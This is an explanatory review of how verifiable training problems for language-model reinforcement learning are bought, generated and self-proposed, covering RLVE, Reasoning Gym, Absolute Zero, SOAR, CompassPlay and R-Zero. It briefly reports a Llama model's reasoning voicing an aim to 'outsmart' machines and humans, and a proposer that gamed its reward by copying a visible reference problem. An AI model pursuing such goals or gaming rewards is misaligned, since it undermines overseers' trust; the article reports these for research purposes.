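FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). It then solved the remaining one, and Epoch declared the section saturated. The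 rise took 14 months, and the difference between the two sets could account for only a small part of it.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (2026) presented the revised set as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If mathematicians writing for a public benchmark make that many mistakes, a laboratory buying research-level problems has to budget for extensive review as well as writing.

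Fifty new problems would cost $1 million at $20,000 each, the highest task price that Barber and Denain heard of, so cost alone would not make such a set hard to replace. The $20,000 price was for complex programming work and is only a rough guide to what research mathematicians would charge. Training would also require many more than 50 problems, and few people could write or check them.

Strong models now have little trouble with older archives either. The Yandex team tested a model with 80 billion parameters before any reinforcement learning, and it solved 96.7% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, the American competition, at least once in 32 attempts. The figure had been 33.3% before an extra stage of pretraining on worked solutions to hard problems.

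Familiarity explains part of this progress. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 17 models on forum questions from 2023 and 2024, and all of them did worse on the newer ones, with relative drops of about 4% to 24%. The researchers suspect that some of the older questions were in the models' pretraining data, although the questions may also have become harder. A published problem can lose its value as practice without any improvement in reasoning, because models can learn its solution from the internet.

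### Private pools

The counts above cover public collections, but leading laboratories also train on problems that they write, buy or generate, and they do not publish how many they have. Barber and Denain found that laboratories had recently been building more of their own tasks, partly to keep their priorities secret. Some companies can also build tasks from their users' data, as the maker of the programming tool Cursor does.

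A budget gives only a loose estimate of how many tasks a laboratory can buy. If a laboratory spent $1 billion entirely on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 to 5 million. Environments would take part of the money, though, and exclusive rights would raise the price several times over. The industry total is even less clear, because a builder can sell the same non-exclusive task to several laboratories.

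Even the sellers often do not know how customers use their tasks. One founder found it hard to say whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for models to imitate. Outsiders cannot measure how fast the private supply is running out, because only the laboratories know how solve rates on those tasks change from one model to the next.

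## RLVE: problems generated by programs with adjustable difficulty

A laboratory that buys problems one at a time has to keep buying more, because some become useless each time its model improves. A procedural generator, a program that produces new problems from a template, takes effort to write once and then supplies problems at almost no cost. The multiplication template described earlier is one example, but someone had to lengthen the numbers as the model improved, and it gave practice only in multiplication.

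In *RLVE* (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) addressed the first weakness by adjusting the difficulty to the model's results and the second by writing 400 different problem generators. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### The parts of an environment

An RLVE environment consists of an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting environment, the template asks the model to put a list of numbers in ascending order, and the generator fills in the list with random numbers. The verifier sorts the same list with an ordinary program and compares the result with the model's answer.

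A whole number d, starting at 0, sets the difficulty. A sorting problem at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is 3 at level 0, about 8 at level 10 and about 20 at level 20. If the model's list has the right length, its reward is the share of numbers in the right place, raised to the tenth power. A model that places 18 of 20 numbers correctly receives 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

The model may not run programs, although the verifier may. Zeng and colleagues compare this with teaching a pupil long multiplication even though calculators exist, because the aim is to train reasoning, not to get lists sorted. They adapted many environments from programming contests. A contestant would write a program, but the model has to work out the program's output by hand.

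Some verifiers can check an answer without solving the problem. In the integration environment, the generator invents a function F, differentiates it and asks the model for a function with that derivative. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and checks that the result matches. Differentiating is mechanical, but integrating a randomly chosen function may be impossible with ordinary formulas. The Sudoku generator similarly starts from a completed grid and blanks out cells. Since nobody has to be able to solve the resulting problems, they can in principle be too hard for people.

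### The rule that raises the level

For each environment, the training program keeps a lowest and a highest level, both starting at 0. It draws the level of each new problem at random from this range and counts the model's successes only at the highest level. Once it has at least 128 rollouts there (16 on each of eight problems), it raises the highest level by one if the verifier accepted at least 90% of them. It then restarts the count, whether or not the level changed. The range covers at most four levels, so the lowest level eventually moves up too.

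Suppose the difficulty range for sorting problems is 17 to 20, with lists of about 15 to 20 numbers. If the model gets 116 of 128 rollouts right, the range becomes 18 to 21, and the longest lists have about 22 numbers. If it gets 110 right, the range stays the same. The range never moves down and has no upper limit.

A learner playing an equal opponent wins about half the time, whereas this rule raises the difficulty only when the learner solves 90% of problems at the hardest level. At that solve rate, 81% of groups of 16 rollouts still contain both successes and failures, so that level remains useful when the difficulty increases.

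Zeng and colleagues also had to decide what "harder" means in each environment. They designed the levels so that solving a harder problem includes solving the easier ones. For example, anyone who can sort 21 numbers can sort 20. This ensures that the levels get harder in the right order, but it also means that the top level often demands more of the same skill, such as multiplying longer numbers.

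### Fixed ranges compared

Zeng and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on sorting and on multiplication, comparing the moving difficulty range with fixed ranges of levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. With the lowest range, the model eventually solved every problem, so no group of attempts contained both right and wrong answers, and learning stopped. With the widest range, some problems remained useful, but far fewer than under the moving range, and the model learned less.

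The formula for list length shows why the widest range wastes so much practice. About 63% of its sorting levels involve more than 100 numbers. Above level 83, the list has more than 8,192 numbers, so a correct answer would not fit within the model's 8,192-token response limit.

The middle range had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from the same levels, but the moving range still did about as well or better. Searching for a good fixed range is possible for one environment but impractical for hundreds. When the team trained four models on 256 environments together, the highest levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, so in some environments a model had not yet mastered even the simplest problems. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than the moving range for all four models.

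### Gains on outside tests

For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had already been trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving. Further training on all 400 RLVE environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continued training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

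The comparison supports the view that a shortage of useful problems was limiting the model. The evidence that adjustable difficulty caused the gain is weaker, because the RLVE run changed both the problems and how they were chosen, and a saturated model might have gained from any new problems. The tests of fixed against moving difficulty ranges measured performance on generated problems, not on these six outside tests. The comparison is also limited because a different team did the continued run and the model is small.

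A second experiment started from a model without reinforcement learning for reasoning and used the same setup to train it on either RLVE or DeepMath-103K, the filtered mathematics set described earlier. The model trained on RLVE scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and about equally well on the AIME. Building DeepMath-103K cost roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours, and Zeng and colleagues describe RLVE as far cheaper. Their comparison does not include what they call the "substantial human effort" of writing 400 environments.

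Zeng and colleagues trained the four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with each larger collection, even though each environment could produce endless problems. When there was only one environment, it was multiplication, and practice on it transferred less than practice on more varied problems.

### Transfer from Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) had already published more than 100 generators in *REASONING GYM*, covering algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic, algorithms, games and a group of pattern puzzles called cognition. Users can vary a problem's difficulty, its structure and its presentation, such as the names of the variables.

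The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Other combinations had no effect or slightly lowered scores. Training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual puzzles written as text, from 6.5% to 4.2%. Within the games category, training raised the score on an unseen game from 0% to 3.3%, which is fewer than two correct answers in a test of 50.

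Gains on established tests were uneven. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen and a Llama model of similar size each gained 0.5 points on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, less than the margin of error. On the competition problems in MATH, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen gained 9.7. The training also rewarded correct formatting, so part of Qwen's gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, as in the single-problem experiments with related models.

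Stojanovski and colleagues also tested adjustable difficulty, on spelling words backwards. They increased the word length whenever the model scored above 70% over 20 steps. This model learned faster than one trained on random lengths and ended up better even on the longest words. The result agrees with RLVE's, although a task this simple is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

### What an exponent measures

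RLVE's results suggest that another kind of problem is worth more than another problem of the same kind. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure by how much. They trained models that use tools over several steps, and counted three things separately:

- An environment is a set of tools, the state they act on, the way they respond and the verifier.
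- A task is a goal to achieve in an environment, such as a new mathematics problem to solve with a Python tool.
- Repeated attempts are further rollouts on the same task in the same environment.

In their main experiment with Qwen3-8B, they varied each count over a 32-fold range while holding the other two fixed. They turned the success rate p on test problems into a loss, L = −ln p, which is 0 when the model always succeeds. They then fitted the curve

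L = F + K × D^(−α)

where D is the count, K is a constant, F is a floor that more data cannot lower, and α is the exponent. Doubling D multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 2^(−α). For environments, α is 0.41 and 2^(−0.41) is 0.75, so each doubling removes about a quarter of that part.

As an illustration, suppose the loss is 0.50 and the floor is 0.10, close to the fitted value. The success rate is e^(−0.50), or 60.7%. Doubling the environments shrinks the part above the floor from 0.40 to 0.30. The loss is now 0.40 and the success rate 67.0%. The same calculation for the other exponents gives:

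| What doubles | Exponent | Success rate after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 67.4% |
| Environments, with a Python tool | 0.41 | 67.0% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 64.8% |
| Repeated attempts | 0.11 | 62.5% |
| New content in the same environments | 0.07 | 61.8% |

The exponents predict individual runs poorly. In a preliminary sweep with the same model, going from 128 to 256 environments raised the success rate only from 30.4% to 31.2%, whereas the fitted curve with a floor of 0.10 would put it near 40%. The team's full formula has separate terms for tasks and attempts, which extra environments do not reduce, and these could account for some of the difference. But the whole loss reportedly fell by about a quarter per doubling in the main sweep, which is hard to reconcile with the preliminary figures.

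He, Chen and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents for environments, tasks and attempts, not their values. That order held in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject they tried.

### New instances and new worlds

The exponent of 0.41 comes from an experiment in which every environment was a version of the same Python tool. The versions could differ in whether they remembered variables between calls or cut off long output, and He, Chen and colleagues call such differences structure. A world is something larger with its own state, such as a code repository, an app or a website. The exponent for worlds, 0.44, comes from software, app and web tasks, where the exponent for structure was only 0.28.

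In a more direct experiment that does not depend on a fitted curve, the researchers kept 64 environments and the same amount of compute, and changed only the mix of environments. With 64 variants of a single code repository, the model solved 18.0% of problems from repositories it had not seen. With eight variants of each of eight repositories, it solved 26.1%. For apps, the same change raised the score from 28.1% to 36.5%.

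The exponent of 0.07 is for the opposite case, in which the team kept the environments' structure fixed and increased only the number of random seeds, the starting values from which a generator produces different content. This helped less than repeating attempts did. Sorting an endless supply of new lists is similar practice, which fits the weak results that Zeng and colleagues got from multiplication alone.

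But the two studies use the word "environment" differently. An RLVE environment is a type of problem that the model answers in text, and He, Chen and colleagues count RLVE as a way of making tasks. Their exponent for environments therefore does not predict the value of a 401st RLVE generator. By their definition, adding a Sudoku generator to a sorting generator is closer to adding tasks. Their task count merges problems with very similar wording, so thousands of sorting problems might count as only a few tasks.

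### Mixing synthetic and real data

Too much synthetic data can also do harm. He, Chen and colleagues replaced growing shares of real data with synthetic data and recorded the ratio at which the success rate fell 5% below the rate from training on real data alone.

| Synthetic data | Synthetic-to-real ratio at collapse | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 9.4 | 90% |
| Tasks | 3.4 | 77% |
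| Repeated attempts | 1.4 | 58% |

Their explanation is that some kinds of data get stricter checks from outside the model than others. A synthetic environment is a program, so running it exposes many of its faults at every step. A synthetic task is checked only through its reward, and attempts sampled from a model mostly reproduce that model's tendencies.

The ratios are approximate. The team also estimates that synthetic tasks stop being better than real ones at 4.0, but on a falling curve that point should come before the 5% loss at 3.4.

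RLVE has a collapse ratio of 3.4 in this study, but the study did not use the 400 hand-made environments. To treat all methods equally, the researchers had the same language model generate the data for each. Zeng and colleagues trained entirely on generated problems, and their model still improved on outside tests, though it had already trained on 136,000 problems from an ordinary set. The collapse ratio probably depends on what a model learned before and on how carefully someone checked the generators.

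### Unlimited supply and the problem of allocation

He, Chen and colleagues claim that data for training models to use tools is now "effectively unbounded in supply". On this view, laboratories should decide which kind of data to spend their budget on, rather than how much more to collect. In one comparison, two runs with the same number of tokens and the same compute differed by 14 points in success rate because they divided the data differently. The researchers also used their fitted curves to choose an allocation for a larger model and budget than those they had fitted. A run with that allocation reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for one that spent almost everything on repeated attempts.

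The claim is convincing for instances but much weaker for worlds, which were the most valuable kind of data in the study. The team had 11 repositories, 9 apps and 5 websites for training, and says it was limited by the number of real worlds it could obtain, not by its budget. Structures were limited too, because the generators could combine their features in only 384 ways (4 × 4 × 3 × 8). The recommended allocation called for 500 environments, so the researchers reused existing structures in other worlds. Someone would have to design new features to go beyond 384 structures.

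He, Chen and colleagues estimate that buying new worlds is the best use of money until a world costs about $40, and that a repository with a working verifier probably costs more than that. A copy of an ordinary website costs hundreds of times the $40 threshold at the prices reported earlier. But their largest budget was only about 160 GPU-hours. A laboratory that spends far more on each run and reuses a world across many runs could justify a much higher price.

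### Who writes the generators

The supply of distinct generators is also finite, and people wrote all 400 of RLVE's. Many began as contest problems, including one from a 2018 Chinese olympiad in informatics. Turning such a problem into a generator produces unlimited instances, but the idea still came from a person. Problem types are then in short supply, rather than problems. This is much less limiting, since training on 400 types improved a model that had stopped improving on 136,000 individual problems.

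Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write environments and found it hard to maintain quality without people. Templates could be ambiguous, generators could produce invalid or repetitive problems, and verifiers could misjudge unusual answers. The models also often struggled to invent problems that, like the integration one, are much easier to check than to solve. A faulty verifier is worse than a wrong stored answer because it can misjudge answers to every problem its generator produces.

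The later paper *ReSyn* (2026) is more optimistic. It says the manual effort of designing environments limits their variety, and uses a language model to write the code for both the generator and the verifier. Training on these environments improved scores by 14% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and by 27% on its more difficult successor. These are relative gains, so a 27% improvement would raise a score of 10% to 12.7%. The results show that models can write useful generators, but not that the supply of new problem types will keep growing.

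Combining generators also gets more from a fixed collection. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) feeds the answer to one problem into the next, so a model might have to find the shortest route through a network and then factorise its length. If programs can check both steps, they can check the chain. Four hundred generators would give 160,000 ordered pairs if every answer could serve as the next input, though many could not. A chain demands more of the model than a longer list does, because the model must choose and connect skills over a longer solution, but every problem in the chain still comes from the original collection.

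None of these generators responds to a learner as an opponent does. RLVE adjusts one difficulty number per environment, on a scale that a person set in advance. It cannot invent a new type of problem when the model has a weakness that no environment covers. Training a model to write the tasks would remove that limit, but it would also remove the human check on their quality.

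## Absolute Zero: a model that writes and solves its own programming tasks

RLVE's generators can make a sorting problem longer but cannot invent a new kind of problem. A language model can do so by writing programs, provided that something outside the model checks that each task makes sense and determines its answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year, does both by running the program in Python.

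### One program, three kinds of task

Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Suppose the program removes the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest. For the input [3, 4, 5], it returns 8. Hiding one part of the triplet creates a task:

- **Deduction.** The solver gets the program and [3, 4, 5] and has to work out the 8 by reasoning.
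- **Abduction.** The solver gets the program and the 8 and has to find an input that produces it. The list [1, 7] is as good an answer as [3, 4, 5], so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
- **Induction.** The solver gets several input-output pairs and a short message about the program, and has to write a program that fits. It sees only half of the pairs, and the hidden half catches a program that merely lists the known answers.

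The same model writes the tasks as proposer and attempts them as solver. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer receives an earlier program and adds new inputs and a message. Each answer comes from running the program or from the proposer's triplet of program, input and output, so it is known without anyone solving the task.

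A proposal has to pass three checks. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use any module on a banned list, such as those that give access to the operating system. It must also be deterministic, meaning it returns the same output every time, which Zhao and colleagues test by running it twice. A program that tossed a fair coin would pass this test half the time, but the banned list also includes Python's module for random numbers.

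A buffer stores every valid task, whether or not it earned the proposer a reward. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six random past triplets and an instruction to write something different. If the proposer produces too few valid tasks, the buffer also supplies old ones. Zhao and colleagues manually added a single triplet to the buffer, whose program returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model wrote the initial set of tasks from that triplet.

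Each training step can include up to 64 new tasks of each of the three types, so a run of 500 steps can produce up to 96,000 proposals. The solver trains on one attempt per task. Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. As a result, a task that the model always solves can still change the model.

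### The proposer's reward

To set the proposer's reward, the solver makes eight attempts at each new task. If s is the share that succeeds, the reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right in 7 of 8. The maximum is 0.875, for a single success. Aiming for the maximum is risky, because a solver with a true success rate of one in eight on a task will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward.

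The average reward for a task with true solve rate p follows from this rule:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

| True solve rate | Average reward | Chance that 8 attempts give mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 26% | 0.65 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

The proposer's average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. Tasks with solve rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely to produce a mix of successes and failures, but the harder ones earn nearly five times as much on average, so the rule pushes the proposer towards hard tasks. In chess, two identical players split their decisive games evenly by symmetry, whereas in Absolute Zero the proposer has to learn to keep the solve rate near 26% as the solver improves.

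A task can easily be hard without being useful for training. For example, a program could scramble its input with a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. An abduction task based on it would be far too hard for any person, and the solver would learn nothing from it. The proposer would get no reward either, since all eight attempts would fail, and Python's hashing modules are banned anyway.

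### Results against models trained on collected problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the general one and Coder, which specialises in programming. They used three coding tests and six mathematics tests to compare both with models that other teams had trained on collected problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on 57,000 mathematics and science problems, SimpleRL-Zoo on 8,500 mathematics problems, and AceCoder and CodeR1 on coding problems.

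| Model | Starting model | Collected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| AceCoder (better of two) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
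| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |

Absolute Zero's headline result is a 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model, but the two runs had different starting models. Among runs that started from the same general model, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero and half a point ahead of SimpleRL-Zoo. Training on self-written tasks alone therefore worked roughly as well as training on thousands of collected problems. The best mathematics specialists stayed ahead in their own subject. PRIME-Zero, which trained on 484,000 problems, most of them mathematical, averaged 45.8% in mathematics but 37.2% in coding. In coding, the Coder version of Absolute Zero finished 0.3 points ahead of CodeR1, the best coding specialist.

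Training on programs alone raised the mathematics average by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for Coder. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models trained on collected coding problems, which gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That average exaggerates Absolute Zero's advantage in transfer, because four of the six started from Qwen's Instruct model, which already scored 37.0% in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points Coder gained with Absolute Zero.

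Stronger starting models also gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on SimpleRL's collected mathematics problems.

### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning, which used no collected questions or answers. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues find that this background matters. Coder started 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. They compare their method with AlphaZero, which had no such earlier training.

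The proposed tasks also show that the model's knowledge came from human-written text. They include string manipulation, dynamic programming (solving a problem by breaking it into smaller ones) and finding the area of a triangle by Heron's formula, all of which are textbook material. People chose the three task types, wrote the prompts and set the reward rule. The model still depends on human-written material, but it learns from that material once, in pretraining, and can then turn it into many checkable tasks.

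Qwen's own Instruct version of the general model is a fair comparison. Its developers trained it on about a million examples to imitate and 150,000 pairs for reinforcement learning, and it averages 46.7% on the same tests. Absolute Zero started from the same base and reached 46.8% without any of those examples, about the same result as ordinary training. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from learning to give a final answer in the expected form, as in the single-problem experiments with Qwen2.5-Math.

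People also see less of what a model is practising when it writes its own tasks. While training the Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found a passage in its reasoning that described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, but they conclude that such systems still need oversight.

### How much the trained proposer adds

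Unlike simply asking a model for tasks, Absolute Zero rewards the proposer. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this reward contributes by removing one component at a time, using the general model, which averaged 39.8% before training.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8% |
| Proposer writes tasks but does not train | 45.4% |
| Proposer sees no past triplets | 43.8% |
| No induction tasks | 43.8% |
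| Deduction tasks only | 43.3% |

When the proposer was not trained, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points, or 80%. Removing the past examples or a task type reduced the gain by more than twice as much, so the variety of the tasks apparently mattered more than the reward for writing them.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the proposer, repeated the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Coder model. It used three coding tests and five mathematics tests, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those above.

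| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% | – |
| Only the solver trained | 55.0% | 48.0% | 1 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 3 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% | 3 |

Training with Absolute Zero's reward scored 1.9 points higher in coding than training the solver alone, and 0.3 points lower in mathematics. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so a second run could change them. The three runs with Absolute Zero's reward had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics, so the mathematics difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the coding advantage is probably real but small. Solver training alone again accounts for about four-fifths of the coding gain.

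In the solver-only version, the tasks still change as the solver learns, because both roles share one set of parameters, so the problem set isn't fixed. Dropping the proposer's training also barely reduces compute. A solver-only run took 70 GPU-hours and a full one 71, because the model still writes 192 tasks per step and attempts each of them several times. Training the proposer adds a point or two, so a trainer may as well keep it.

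In AlphaStar's experiments, by contrast, leaving the latest version of the agent out of the practice opponents hurt performance far more. The learner needed an opponent that improved along with it. In Absolute Zero, most of the benefit comes from having a capable model that writes varied tasks and a reliable verifier, before the proposer learns anything about the solver's weaknesses.

### What changes during training

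Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied how Absolute Zero changes Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They collected 800 deduction tasks that the proposer had written at different points in a run, and had the trained and base models each attempt every task eight times. The later tasks were harder, and the trained model adapted its response length to the difficulty more than the base model did. The proposer therefore produces something like a curriculum.

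The harder tasks did not clearly extend what the model could solve. The trained models outperformed their base models with few attempts per problem but did worse with many. Yue and colleagues had found the same crossover in training on fixed problem sets. With Absolute Zero, the loss at many attempts was not statistically significant, so the method seems to preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary training does.

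Chae and colleagues also argue formally that Absolute Zero cannot reach solutions to which the base model gives zero probability, because it is verifiable-reward training on tasks from a particular source and such training has this limit. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the argument alone does not rule out much. In practice, a solution that the model would write once in a billion attempts is also out of reach, and the measurements are better evidence for that kind of limit.

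The variety of the model's output fell during training, as it does with fixed problem sets. It fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer was not trained, probably because only one role was updating the shared parameters. Chae and colleagues suggest directly rewarding variety in the proposer's tasks.

They also replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of 50%:

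r = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5| if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

With 2 successes in 8, the proposer now earns 0.5 instead of 0.75, and with 4 it earns 1 instead of 0.5. The change lowered final validation accuracy by 2%, although R-Zero, a system that writes its own mathematics problems, had used the same reward successfully. Chae and colleagues conclude that the reward's shape matters less than other parts of the method, but they call the proposer the critical component. The solver-only results support calling it critical only if the reason is that it writes the tasks, not that it is trained to write them. The study covers only one self-play system and two small models.

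### Measuring improvement directly

Any reward based on the solve rate treats equally hard tasks as equally useful. Suppose the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts on each of two tasks. One involves adding up a very long list, and the other needs a technique the solver rarely thinks of. The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for each, though practice on the second would probably help the solver with many more problems.

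*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer for how much the solver improves. Its method, SOAR, starts from mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, failed in all 128 attempts. Training on these directly gives almost no signal. The proposer writes its own questions and answers in groups of 64, without ever seeing the hard problems. A copy of the solver trains on one group for 10 short steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The group's reward is the copy's accuracy minus the solver's accuracy before this training, averaged over several parallel copies.

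If the solver gets 1 of the 64 hard problems right before training on the group and 3 afterwards, all 64 questions in the group receive a reward of 2/64, or about 0.03. The trained copies are normally discarded, so each group starts from the same solver. But when the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best copy becomes the new starting point, and later questions are rewarded for improving that better solver.

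On hard problems held out from the MATH collection, a directly trained model solved 9.6% at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions to the training raised that by 9.3 points. Direct training with four times as many rollouts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points, so extra compute does not explain the result. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

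Sundaram and colleagues also trained three proposers with a solve-rate reward like Absolute Zero's. One produced questions that helped the solver little or not at all. The solve-rate proposers' questions were also much less varied, equivalent to about 11 distinct concepts per 128 questions, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for proposers rewarded for improvement. This is proposer collapse. But these proposers wrote their own answers, with no program to check them, so the experiment does not show that Absolute Zero would collapse too.

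Checking the answers mattered less than one might expect. A stronger language model judged 63% of the questions behind SOAR's gains to be well posed, but only 33% to have a fully correct solution. The solve-rate proposers' solutions were correct more often, at 55%, yet their questions helped less. Varied and coherent practice may be enough for a stuck solver to start improving. This may not apply to a model that already solves many of its problems, because wrong answers would teach it mistakes.

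Training on 128 random human-written problems worked about as well as training on all 6,750 problems in the MATH training set, while SOAR's questions achieved 75% of the full set's gain on MATH and 50% on HARP. SOAR is therefore useful mainly when suitable easier problems aren't available. It also takes a lot of compute, because every reward requires training copies of the solver. *GASP* (2026), which describes another system that uses hard target problems to guide the coding tasks it writes, adds that the improvement signal can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

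### Comparing gradients

CompassPlay estimates the same benefit without training a copy. For any problem with a known answer, one can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. If the gradients of two problems point in a similar direction, a small training step on one also reduces the error on the other. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient g of the proposed task and the average gradient G of a reference set:

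r = (g · G) ÷ (|g| × |G|)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For example, if a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4), a task with gradient (4, 3) gets a reward of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with gradient (4, −3) gets (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. If the solver solved each task in 2 of 8 attempts, Absolute Zero would give both the same reward.

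Without dividing by the lengths, a task could earn a higher reward just by having a large gradient. In one run of each, the cosine beat the undivided product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics. As in Absolute Zero, a task qualifies for the reward only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The evidence is stronger in coding, where the lead is about three and a half times its standard error. In mathematics it is only about one and a half times, because CompassPlay's three runs varied widely. Calculating the gradients also increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. With both methods stopped at 69 GPU-hours, the lead shrinks to 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

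The CompassPlay team built its own version of SOAR because no public code existed. Running it for 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than 200 steps of CompassPlay took, and the model scored lower in both subjects than it had at the start. The comparison is informative about compute but not about quality, because it was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, and SOAR was designed for a small model stuck on problems it never solved.

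Both remedies reintroduce human-written problems. SOAR needs a set of hard problems to measure progress on, and CompassPlay's coding experiment used 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions as its reference set. The solver never trains on these problems and the proposer never sees them, but they determine which coding tasks earn a reward. Because the reward favoured tasks that would help with mathematics, the gain in mathematics is not purely transfer from code. Hiding the reference set from the proposer also appears to be important. In a separate theorem-proving experiment, a proposer that could see its reference problem learned to write renamed copies of it.

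## R-Zero: self-written mathematics problems without a checker

The answers in Absolute Zero are reliable because Python computes them. Most mathematics problems are written in ordinary language, so they cannot be run as code to get the right answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains on such problems without collected questions or a checker. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

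### The training loop

R-Zero starts from two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for 5 steps while the solver stays fixed. The proposer writes competition-style questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far the ten answers agree.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
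3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it does not.

If a is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the proposer's reward is

r = 2 × min(a, 1 − a)

R-Zero gives a question a reward of 0.2 when nine of ten answers agree, and the maximum of 1 when the answers split evenly. Later papers leave out the factor of 2 in this reward. The reward that Chae and colleagues tried in Absolute Zero has the same shape but uses the share of correct answers, whereas R-Zero uses the share of answers that agree with each other. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half by the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, a(1 − a), which is largest there and sets a lower limit on how far the solver is from the best policy.

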